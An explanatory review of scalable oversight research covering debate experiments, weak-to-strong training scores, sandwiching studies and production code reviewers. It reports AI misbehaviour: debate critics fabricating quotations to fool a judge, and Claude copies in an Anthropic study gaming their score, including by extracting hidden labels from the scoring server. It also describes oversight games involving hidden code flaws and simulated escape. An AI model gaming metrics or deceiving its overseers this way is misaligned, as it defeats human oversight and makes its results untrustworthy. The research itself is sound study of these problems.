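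Peak accuracy was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with training on the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the judge alone and training on the correct answers, or 45%. Kenton and colleagues compared peak accuracies, but someone without the correct answers could not tell when to stop training. A comparison at the end of training would favour debate by more. The gap is also under 5 points, and the 77.3% ceiling comes from one training run.

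Debate succeeded only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. Without a limit, the critic won almost every time with very long answers, which the judge favoured. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before deciding, the critic fabricated quotations and the judge often believed them. Kenton and colleagues think that an unrestricted critic will probably learn to exploit the judge. They report that Wells and colleagues, in a similar 2026 experiment on easier mathematics, got more accurate answers but also a critic that won with spurious objections.

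These are one model's weaknesses, and people have their own. A word limit that stops a critic from exploiting Flash Lite may not be the right protection for a tired human reader. But Kenton and colleagues suggest that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next. In that case, experiments like theirs would directly test the kind of overseer developers use.

### Widening the gap

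All of these experiments used a few fixed pairs of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseen model pulls ahead. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it, had many pairs of models play, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is:

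1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating as overseer and another as opponent, and compared both with the model's general ability. An overseer wins 50% of the time against an opponent with an equal rating, and about 9% of the time against one rated 400 points higher.

In the debate game, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the opponent. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to test truthfulness, judges' ratings rose with their general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat, so stronger debaters were no harder to judge. One reason is that both debaters are equally strong, so their improvements tend to cancel out. The results were similar on QuALITY and a logic task, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, judges hardly improved either. In a different game, where the opponent hides a malicious flaw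 in code, opponents gained more from extra ability than overseers did.

Engels and colleagues then modelled nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which in turn oversees a stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. For a final model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, they estimated success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for hidden code flaws and 9.4% for a simulated escape. All four rates are lower for stronger final models.

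The figure for debate is less encouraging than its lead suggests. Engels and colleagues modelled the game on the 2024 experiments by Kenton's team, in which judges chose between two answers, so random guessing would succeed about half the time. Nesting also adds nothing if debaters' ratings are completely flat, because the weakest judge's first debate is then as hard as a debate between the strongest models, and each further step lowers the overall chance of success.

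The rise in judges' ratings is also ambiguous. On TruthfulQA, nothing is hidden from the judge, so a more capable judge is more likely to know the answer before the debate starts. A higher win rate could come from that knowledge or from greater skill at weighing arguments.

### The same debates shown to people and to models

Carro and colleagues showed how large this problem can be. They gave language models the same debates about obscure science that people had judged, and asked the models for their answers before and after reading each debate.

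| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2 improved by more than chance could explain. The commercial models could already answer most of the questions correctly, although Claude Opus 4.5, which played the debaters, outperforms all of them on general tests. Measured against a perfect score, GPT-5.2 recovered 37% of the gap and people recovered 28%, even though the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by only a third as much as people's. The same gain in accuracy closes a larger share of the gap for a judge that starts closer to a perfect score.

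Carro and colleagues tried to make the models ignorant by instructing them to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. Average accuracy before the debate fell to about 50%, but the models did not then behave like uninformed people. Debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% when it had been given a false belief and raised it slightly when it had been given a true one. Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered somewhat better from false beliefs, rising from 3.5% to 20.2%. A model given such an instruction may only be acting out the belief, whereas a mistaken person does not know the right answer.

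Pooling answers by confidence had worked well with groups of people, but with three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 it produced a gain of less than 3 points, which was not statistically significant. When Carro and colleagues required three copies to agree, the group became less accurate, because copies in the minority usually switched to the majority's answer whether they were right or wrong.

Bowman wanted weaker models to give an early indication of what would work with people. In this case, a team that had piloted debate on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o would probably have dropped it before finding that it moved people towards the truth.

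## Scores proposed for comparing oversight methods

The studies with model judges reported accuracy, macro-F1, Elo ratings and shares of a gap, so readers can rarely compare one study's results with another's. Two scores came closest to a common measure. Performance gap recovered measures how much a strong model can learn from a weaker model's flawed labels. Agent score difference measures how much higher a judge scores an AI system when the system argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood.

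### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, introduced performance gap recovered in December 2023. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and used it to label new examples, some of them wrongly. Then they trained a much larger model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on the correct labels. The score is:

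performance gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

The weak model's accuracy is the floor, and the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels is the ceiling. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same steps and formula and cites other papers that follow the procedure.

A strong model that only learned to copy its teacher would score 0. Burns and colleagues hoped for a higher score, because a model trained on a vast amount of text may already be able to do the task. The weak labels then only have to indicate which task people want done.

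The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. The strong model's score varied greatly across the three kinds of task.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, turned into two-way choices | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest strong models | An extra training term that encourages the strong model to trust its own predictions |
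| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people preferred | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the strong model on the replies without the human ratings |

The extra term helped most when the gap between the models was largest. With the smallest teacher and the largest strong model, it raised the median score on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. But it made results slightly worse for smaller strong models, and no method worked on every task. Plain training did worst on the ChatGPT data, the task closest to how developers train assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human ratings would probably work poorly for superhuman models without better methods.

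Burns and colleagues noted that this experiment resembles sandwiching, but it involves no people, expert or otherwise. The weak model labels its examples once and never questions the strong model, reads an argument or checks an answer with help. Because the quality of the supervision is fixed, the experiment tests only how well training on it works. A score of 80% therefore doesn't show whether a person listening to a debate would notice a false claim. Burns and colleagues considered the two lines of work complementary, since better oversight would improve the labels and better training would make better use of them.

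They also thought that researchers could use their set-up to compare oversight methods. Kenton and colleagues did something like this in 2026, when they reported that debate training had recovered 45% of the performance gap on competition mathematics. But they used a different floor, the accuracy of the strong model after training with the unaided judge. Burns and colleagues would have used the weak model's own accuracy. Kenton and colleagues measured that too, and their judge solved 66.7% of the problems. With this floor, the score for debate is:

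(74.7 − 66.7) / (77.3 − 66.7) = 8.0 / 10.6, or about 76%

By the same calculation, training with the unaided judge already recovers 56%. Both floors are sensible, but the 45% and the figures from 2023 measure different quantities and are not directly comparable.

The ceiling can also shift. Training on the ChatGPT replies without their ratings also improved the strong model that was later trained on the correct labels. Burns and colleagues therefore measured the ceiling again with this extra step included, because the old ceiling would have made the method look better than it was. The method still raised the score by roughly 10 to 20 points.

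### Scores that depend on the teacher's mistakes

Two teachers with the same accuracy can produce very different scores. Burns and colleagues showed this by starting with correct labels and flipping some until the error rate matched the weak model's. They flipped labels at random in one version, and in others they flipped the labels of the longest examples or of the examples the strong model was surest about. The amount the strong model learned varied widely across these versions.

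Random errors do little harm because the strong model finds no pattern in them and learns the correct rule. Predictable errors are worse because the model can learn them too. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding a sentence to every question that stated the weak model's opinion, which made it trivial to copy. The average score fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to about 0.05 with the extra term that had worked so well before.

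This is a serious problem for using the score to measure oversight, because human mistakes may be easy for models to predict. Models learn from huge amounts of human writing and are good at predicting what people will say, including what they will get wrong. The larger models in the 2023 experiments copied their teachers' mistakes less than the smaller ones did, but the teachers were small language models, which nobody had trained the larger models to predict. Burns and colleagues expected this difference to make their results look better than they would with human teachers. They suggested checking the method with people, for example by having eight-year-olds supervise the strongest available models, which would have been closer to sandwiching.

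They also warned that optimism might be misplaced because the strong models had probably seen human answers to many of these questions, or similar ones, in their original training. A superhuman model's most useful knowledge might not appear in anything people have written, and could be harder to draw out.

### What happened when Claude tried to raise the score

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to maximize performance gap recovered. Each copy had its own workspace, and all nine shared a forum and a code store. The copies proposed training methods, ran the experiments and sent their predictions to a server, which returned the score. They had no access to the correct labels and could submit as often as they liked.

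The weak and strong models were small versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models, with about half a billion and 4 billion parameters respectively. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Wen and colleagues reserved two other tasks, judging solutions to mathematics problems and judging code, to test whether the methods worked beyond the main task.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a best score of 0.23. After five more days, the copies of Claude had reached 0.97, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Starting each copy in a different, loosely described direction helped. Without this, the copies soon converged on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score.

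Some of the successful methods were simple. One, which scored 0.68, trained the strong model first on the half of the examples the weak model was most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. A more elaborate method, which scored 0.93, looked inside the strong model, without using any labels, for a pattern that separated true from false. It then gave more weight to examples where this pattern agreed with the weak model.

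The copies also found ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher:

- On mathematics, one noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it.
- On code, one grouped the solutions by which AI model had probably written them, and worked out which groups contained more correct solutions.
- Also on code, copies wrote tests and ran the programs, which revealed whether they worked.
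- Some trained a model many times with different random starting points, kept the version that scored best, and used it to train the next one.
- Some extracted correct labels from the server. They submitted the same predictions twice with one answer changed, and the submission with the higher score contained the right answer.

Wen and colleagues write that they had predicted none of these tricks, although they had worked hard to remove exploitable patterns from the data. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic reported in its announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), that the researchers had caught and disqualified these entries.

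The score of 0.97 also needs some caution because, as Wen and colleagues acknowledged, unlimited submissions had in effect turned their test data into data for choosing between methods. Part of a score obtained this way usually comes from methods that happen to suit those particular examples. In 2023, Burns and colleagues had also checked their methods against correct answers many times, but they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets throughout the project.

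The best evidence is therefore how the methods did on other tasks. Wen and colleagues allowed the settings to change but not the methods.

| Method | Chat replies | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best one found by Claude | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Another leading one | Not given separately | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The best method's score of 0.47 on code was still double what the human-tuned methods had achieved. The other method relied heavily on what the strong model could do without any training, and that model was much weaker at judging code than mathematics. A score below 0 means the strong model ended up worse than its teacher.

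Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems it uses to train its products. Accuracy rose by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic called this the most effective method the copies had found, but Wen and colleagues identified it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat data, well below the top score. The method depended on the untrained model clearly preferring one reply in a pair to the other, and its preferences on Anthropic's data were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. Wen and colleagues suspected they had drawn out these preferences poorly, because they had asked the model only for a one-word choice. The trial shows that a high score on two small models need not mean an improvement on a large one, though the methods that weren't tried might still work.

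The study illustrates how optimising a score can make it a worse measure. Performance gap recovered is supposed to rise when a strong model learns more from weak supervision, but it rises whenever the predictions improve. Running the code, for example, gives excellent predictions without any supervision. Such shortcuts mattered little while a few researchers were working on a few methods, because they were trying to understand weak supervision as well as to score highly, but nine tireless searchers given only the score will find them.

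Testing on harder or unfamiliar examples doesn't reliably expose the shortcuts either. Wen and colleagues included such examples in their test data, but the shortcuts still worked on mathematics and code because the same patterns ran through both sets. They recommended searching on several kinds of data at once, then testing on data not used in the search. In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had automated researchers work on 10 failures, including deception and flattery, and optimise several safety benchmarks together while largely preserving the model's general ability. A trick that exploits one dataset helps much less under those conditions.

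### A score for how well honesty pays

In 2025, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues instead asked whether an AI system trained to win a judge's approval gets more of it by telling the truth or by lying. A mechanism that rewards lying as much as telling the truth gives the system no reason to be honest, however accurate the judge is.

Their agent score difference measures this directly. For a question with one true and one false answer, they run the mechanism twice. In one run, they instruct the AI system to argue for the true answer and record the probability that the judge then gives to it, p(true). In the other, they instruct it to argue for the false answer and record the probability that the judge gives to that, p(false). The score is:

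agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.8 to the true answer after hearing an honest adviser, and 0.6 to the false answer after hearing a liar. The score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The honest adviser does better, but the liar still persuades the judge. If the judge believes whatever it hears, both probabilities are 1 and the score is 0. OpenTrust, which can beat real oversight methods on accuracy, therefore scores 0.

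Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argued that earlier debate experiments could not be extended to compare other oversight methods, because those experiments measured the judge's accuracy. That accuracy has to be compared with a baseline, and each of the usual baselines has a flaw. A judge who answers alone may have less information, as when a debate supplies quotations from a story the judge can't see. Ordinary consultancy is easy to beat. An open consultant is as honest as the model playing the role, and later models may be less honest than current ones.

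The agent score difference does not depend on how often advisers lie, so researchers don't have to guess that rate. This would have helped in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, where judges' accuracy depended on how many consultants were lying. Judges sided with honest consultants about 88% of the time and with lying ones 40% of the time. In debates, they sided with the honest debater 84% of the time. If these shares are used as the judge's probabilities, the agent score difference is log 0.88 − log 0.40, or 0.79, for consultancy and log 0.84 − log 0.16, or 1.66, for debate.

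In practice, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on squared errors, because the logarithm becomes infinite when a probability is 0. As they print it, that version simplifies to:

2 × (p(true) − p(false))

The squared-error score runs from −2 to 2 and does not always agree with the logarithmic version. If a second mechanism's judge gives 0.5 to the true answer and 0.3 to the false one, the mechanism scores 0.4 with squared errors, the same as the first example. With logarithms it scores 0.51, compared with 0.29 for the first example, because the ratio between the probabilities is larger.

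The simplified form also weakens the case against the older experiments. If an adviser argues for the true answer half the time, the judge's average belief in the true answer is one half plus a quarter of this score. The squared-error version therefore ranks methods exactly as average belief would in such a test. It justifies that test better and avoids the effect of current models' honesty, but it gets no new information from the test.

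### The demonstration and its users

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the score on 100 grade-school math problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible wrong answer to each. Three models from 2024 acted as advisers, two of them both with and without a calculator. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, was the judge. One mechanism, which they named Propaganda, imitated ordinary training on human ratings. In it, the judge read a single argument for one answer and gave its verdict.

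| Mechanism | Agent score difference (squared errors, maximum 2) |
|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Judge questions one adviser (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate ranked first in all four versions, and neither the number of turns nor the order of speaking made a clear difference. Letting the judge question a single adviser was far worse than giving the judge no help, apparently because the conversation gave a lying adviser more chances to mislead the judge.

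Debate's lead over the unaided judge was small. The unaided judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 1.24, which means it gave the true answer an average probability of about 81%. Debate raised this to between 84% and 86%, closing between 17% and 25% of the gap between the unaided score and the maximum score of 2. The judge could do most of this mathematics itself, so the experiment is a weak test of supervising a model that knows much more than its overseer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues called the experiment small and demonstrative.

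They also looked at whether debate would keep working as models improved. The agent score difference was higher for debaters who could win more reward in total, and they took this as a sign that more capable debaters would have more reason to be honest. But when two copies of a model debate by speaking at the same time, both quantities depend only on the judge's belief in the true answer, and they rise together as long as the judge leans towards the truth. Some of the pattern is therefore built into the calculation. An earlier post from the same code repository, *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems*, used judges' accuracy instead and found no such benefit from more persuasive debaters when the judge lacked reasoning ability rather than information.

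The team released its software as a Python package called SOlib. To test a new oversight method, a researcher describes it in a short program and chooses the models and a set of questions with known answers. The package then runs the comparison. No published study from outside the team appears to have used it. Engels and colleagues cited the paper about two months after it appeared and described the framework, but they rated models with Elo because they wanted to know how oversight changes with ability. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy, which the package was built to do, but chose macro-F1 as their score. Kenton and colleagues measured the correlation between their judge's verdicts and the correct ones.

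### Both scores against the five requirements

| Requirement | Performance gap recovered | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tasks and roles | Partly met: Anthropic published tasks, models and baselines, but most studies choose their own | Not met: the software fixes the procedure and leaves the questions and models open |
| One score | One formula with different floors | Two versions that can rank methods differently |
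| Comparison across methods and years | Suits only methods that train a model | Suits any method in which a judge reacts to an answer |
| Cheap to repeat | Yes | Yes |
| A higher score means better oversight | Doubtful, since nobody checks any answers | More plausible, though the lies are staged |

Both scores take few resources to compute because they use models in place of people. Each training run in the Anthropic study took under two hours, and the debate demonstration needed only 100 questions. Neither score needs an expert if the correct answers are already known, but this requirement limits both to questions that people can settle.

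Results from different years are hard to compare. Performance gap recovered can be used as models improve because each new pair gets its own floor and ceiling, but the result still depends on the distance between the two models. On chess puzzles, the score fell as the strong model grew and the teacher stayed the same. A 0.4 from one pair may be a greater achievement than a 0.6 from another. The agent score difference has no floor, so a judge who knows more gets a higher score before any oversight begins. To compare results over time, researchers would have to keep the same judge for years or report the gain over the judge working alone.

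The agent score difference has a clear advantage on the last requirement because half of its runs contain a lying agent. Reporting p(false) separately would show how readily the judge believes a lying agent, which accuracy does not show. Performance gap recovered does not measure this either. In their plan for using such training on more advanced systems, Burns and colleagues also assumed that a newly pretrained model would not be deceiving anyone.

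The agent score difference, however, relies on lies from models that have been told to lie, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledged that the results hold only if such models imitate real deception reasonably well. A high average can also hide a serious failure. Suppose that on 99 questions the judge gives the true answer 0.9 and the false answer 0.1, for a score of 1.6 each. On the last question, it gives the true answer 0.5 and the false answer 1, for a score of −1. The average is still 1.57, but if the last question was whether a piece of code would let an AI system copy itself out of its developer's control, that one error could be disastrous. Sudhir and colleagues proposed reporting the worst scores as well, but left this for later work.

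## How often the full design was run

Performance gap recovered and the agent score difference are usually computed with models in every role. Among the experiments that kept people as overseers, none ran the whole sandwiching test. Cotra's proposal, together with the procedure that Bowman and colleagues built on it, has five features:

1. The overseers are people who lack something the model has.
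2. Experts or verified answers set the ceiling.
3. Nothing from the experts reaches the overseers or the method before the final comparison.
4. The overseers' judgments train the model, or change it in some other lasting way.
5. The researchers use the result to improve the method, then run the test again.

### Studies with human overseers

Eight of the studies described so far had human overseers, an AI model with knowledge or skill they lacked, and correct answers to score them against.

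| Study | People lack something the model has | Known right answers | Experts kept out | Judgments train the model | Method revised and rerun | Features met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| McAleese and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
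| Recchia and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 4 |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| Jain and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | 3 |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 |

No study has all five features. One has four, five have three, and two have only human overseers and known answers. The 2022 experiment most closely associated with the word "sandwiching" is one of those two. The table leaves out Parrish and colleagues, whose arguments came from hired writers rather than a model, and Saunders and colleagues, who had no expert ceiling.

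The column on experts is generous, giving a study a "no" only where correct answers are known to have reached the overseers or the method early. The 2022 participants saw the right answer after every question. The fact-checking model that Jain and colleagues used had learned from skilled raters' demonstrations. CriticGPT's training also drew on people who knew the answers. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the person who planted a bug in a piece of code then compared several critiques of it, and so could easily tell which ones had caught the bug. On a stricter reading, some of the debate studies might also get a "no", since a judge who takes many cases can learn from feedback between them.

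Every entry in the training column is "no". Recchia and colleagues came close when they gave GPT-3.5 a participant's conversation as an example of how to question itself, but prompting does not change the model. Arnesen and colleagues came closer by training their debater with a model judge that had learned from human judges' decisions. Human judgments therefore shaped the debater's training indirectly, and the debater learned to win debates.

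Two teams revised their method and ran it again. After their first group failed to beat the model, Recchia and colleagues gave a second group more time, better pay and web access. They also changed the model and most other conditions, so the two experiments don't show the effect of any one revision. Jain and colleagues tried several kinds of help and retested the more promising ones with the same pool of raters. One could also read the debate studies from 2022 to 2024 as a single loop run by several teams, who added rebuttals, then hid the story, then used stronger debaters. But each team also changed its judges and comparison conditions.

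### Studies that trained a model without human overseers

Training is common once a weaker model or a program takes over the overseer's job.

| Study | Overseer | Known right answers | Experts kept out | Judgments train the model | Method revised and rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, 2023 | Small model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
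| Yoav and colleagues, 2025 | Programs with built-in flaws | Yes | In the runs with ordinary reward | Yes | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wen and colleagues, 2026 | Small model | Yes | No, the scoring server leaked answers | Yes | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | DeepSeek-R1 playing a user | Yes | In one of two training runs | Only the model asking the questions | No |

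Three of these studies, by Burns, Yoav, Kenton and their colleagues, included everything in the design except the people in at least some of their runs. The revisions mattered in all three. Kenton and colleagues had to cap the length of the critic's arguments before debate worked. Yoav and colleagues first rewarded their model for each word its clue was aiming at, but only if the overseer accepted them all. The model's clues became so cautious that each aimed at a single word, and they had to design a more complicated reward. A study that ran its method only once, as most of the human studies did, would have reported a failure at that point.

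The experiment by Zhou and colleagues is a borderline case. They describe it as the "sandwich" protocol, and one hired person tried the system, but the training relied on simulated users. It also changed only the small model that asks the questions, not Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the specifications and so was the model under supervision. Training on user feedback alone covered two of the five parts of a specification. On the other three, the average score fell from 50.0% to 48.7% when Gemini wrote the specifications, but rose from 60.6% to 61.4% when GPT-5 wrote them.

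### The wider record

Five full-text searches of the preprint server arXiv and two general web searches, each limited to the top results, found no other human study described as sandwiching. The searches did not cover a citation index, PubMed or news archives. They would miss unpublished work inside AI companies. They would also miss studies of the same design that don't use the term, which is probably the larger gap.

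Some papers use "sandwiching" more broadly. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) says sandwiching has been used to assess weak-to-strong generalisation (the training method Burns and colleagues tested) and model-written evaluations that replace human labels. Neither meets the test's central requirement, that a non-expert person oversee a more capable model, so counting them would make sandwiching look more common than it is.

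One large human study fits the design but is not labelled as sandwiching. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach of Jain and colleagues from fact-checking to nine sets of questions, including exam questions, long reading passages and conversations in which someone may be lying. More than 420 people took part, and the model was GPT-5-mini. After Xu and colleagues dropped one set that the model had nearly mastered, the model got 68.9% of the test questions right and the people's majority vote got 49.9%.

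The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached about 78% accuracy. The actual rule relied on how confident each side was. It reached 69.3%, 0.4 points above the model alone, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

Xu and colleagues then showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on the questions where the model was least sure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. That closed 14% of the gap between people alone and a perfect score, and 1% of the gap between the model alone and a perfect score. The test set had 122 questions, so the lead over the model was less than one question. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which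 could have been chance.

Another kind of help split each question into parts and gave people the parts where the model had low confidence. It worked on reading passages but failed on all three deception-detection datasets. Xu and colleagues suspected that the parts covered the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI was being deceptive.

This study has only the first two features. It used correct answers to a separate 40% of the questions to set the rule for when to consult a person. This is better practice than choosing the rule on the test questions, but the method still uses verified answers. The study did not use the judgments to train a model. Nine human studies, including this one, have at least two of the five features, and three of the nine have exactly two.

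Researchers' remarks fit this count. In November 2022, Bowman and colleagues presented sandwiching as a research agenda and included one experiment to show that it was workable. Around the same time, about 20 months after Cotra's post, a reviewer who admired the post wrote that there had not been much sandwiching work to judge it by. The main follow-up the reviewer knew of was the Bowman group's work on artificial sandwiching. The reviewer had suggested several projects modelled on the post, but none was finished.

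*FindTheFlaws* (2025), which introduces a collection of annotated errors for oversight research, reviewed the earlier experiments and singled out the one by Bowman and colleagues for its use of sandwiching. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that scalable oversight had "largely been discussed in theoretical, rather than practical, terms", and Xu and colleagues described empirical tests of methods such as debate as limited. Researchers introducing a new experiment have some reason to stress how little came before it, but the 2022 reviewer, who had no such reason, reached the same view.

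### Use in production

Ordinary use at an AI company could also show that a method works, without a formal sandwiching test. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no record of such use. The companies' own publications mostly support that finding, with one possible exception, depending on what counts as a scalable oversight protocol.

OpenAI has the most to report of any company. In June 2024, it announced that it was beginning to build models like CriticGPT into the process by which people rate ChatGPT's answers, which would have put a method tested with human overseers into production. Eighteen months later, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that research such as CriticGPT had shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Trębacz had co-written the 2024 announcement,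 so this is an informed judgment, but it concerns the review of code before engineers merge it and doesn't show whether raters ever used such a critic.

OpenAI did deploy a successor. An AI reviewer examines every change that the company's engineers propose to its internal code, and by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside users. It can read the whole codebase and run programs, which CriticGPT could not. Trębacz and colleagues wanted it to raise an issue only when this quantity is worth the engineer's attention:

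P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

They accepted that the reviewer would miss some real bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments led to edits. For changes written by people, 53% of the comments led to edits.

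In a talk with the same title, Trębacz called this "scalable oversight in practice". The description is fair, since people use one AI system every day to help them supervise the work of another. But as a test of oversight it lacks what the experiments had, because the overseers are professional engineers, nobody measures how they would have done without the reviewer, and there is no ceiling to compare them with. When Trębacz and colleagues checked how many serious bugs the reviewer caught, they could count only bugs that people had already confirmed. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to judge the comments found it hard to say which were correct. Trębacz described rejecting a comment and discovering after an hour's work that it was right.

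Deployment does offer the repetition that the human experiments lacked. Engineers react to the reviewer's comments, and act on them or ignore them. Trębacz said these responses could provide both continuous evaluation and extra training signals. The signals are noisy because an engineer may accept a wrong comment or come to treat a lack of comments as proof that the code is safe. Trębacz reported that some engineers had already started to rely on the reviewer in this way.

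The code reviewer mainly addresses a shortage of attention. According to *Comprehension Audits*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The paper predicts that the volume will overwhelm human reviewers long before the code is too hard for an expert to understand. The code reviewer is therefore scalable oversight in its original sense of coping with limited attention, whereas sandwiching is about limited skill. The finding of no documented production use still stands for limited skill and for methods such as debate.

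The other two companies provide less evidence. Anthropic tried a weak-to-strong method on Claude Sonnet 4 using its production training systems, but this was an experiment and brought no clear gain. Rohin Shah, who heads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, told Robert Wiblin in a December 2025 interview that his team had plenty of ideas, but that it was difficult to get them into Gemini without interfering with the model's many other requirements. Shah expected to argue for Gemini's safety mainly through AI control, which uses monitoring and restrictions designed to work even if a model is acting against its developers. The published highlights of the interview don't mention any use of debate or a similar protocol, but this is only weak evidence that there was none.

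*Building autoraters for expert level reasoning data*, an undated post by the data-labelling company Scale AI, gives the clearest account of debate in a working pipeline. The company used debating models to check expert-written data before the last human review, and the share of items that the final reviewer flagged fell from 9% to 1%. Scale AI then used the same system to help the experts while they worked. The models were checking the people, which reverses the roles in sandwiching. The drop doesn't prove that the remaining items were correct, since a reviewer who knows that a batch has already passed a check may look at it less closely.

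## Why no standard benchmark followed

Even without running the full design, researchers could have agreed on a set of tasks, a floor and a ceiling, and published scores for others to beat. Five things may explain why they didn't. The facts behind each are documented, but nobody has shown that any of them prevented a benchmark. The table lists the best-supported explanation first.

| Explanation | Facts on record | Inference |
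|---|---|---|
| Models outgrew the tasks | Scores of people and models on the same tests | Slower progress would have let a benchmark last |
| People cost far more than models | Prices, and researchers' own reasons for using cheaper substitutes | Cost put teams off building a shared test |
| Floors move with elicitation | One setting can change a model's score by 23 points | Incomparable results discouraged a common score |
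| Other work came first | Statements by a funder's employee, a reviewer, Anthropic and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute | These priorities are typical and kept people away |
| Success might not carry over to stronger models | Published objections to Cotra's proposal | The objections put anyone off |

The first explanation has the best evidence, but the problem it describes only became serious around the end of 2024. Suitable models had existed for more than three years by then, but nobody had built the benchmark. Cost is the most likely reason, because researchers mentioned it when they replaced experts or overseers with something cheaper.

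### Models outgrew the tasks

The closest thing to a purpose-built sandwiching test is GPQA, a set of hard science questions that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. LabIndex, an anonymous catalogue of benchmarks, describes GPQA as a test created for scalable oversight experiments. That is plausible, since GPQA's eight authors include Bowman, who led the 2022 experiment, and Michael, who led the debate study at New York University.

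GPQA's questions cover biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, PhD-level experts got 65% of them right, while skilled non-experts got 34% even with web access. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. This gap between experts and non-experts is a better starting point than most sandwiching experiments had. One in five of the people Bowman and colleagues recruited turned out to know more, or read faster, than expected, and Recchia and colleagues' participants did about as well as GPT-4 once they could use the web.

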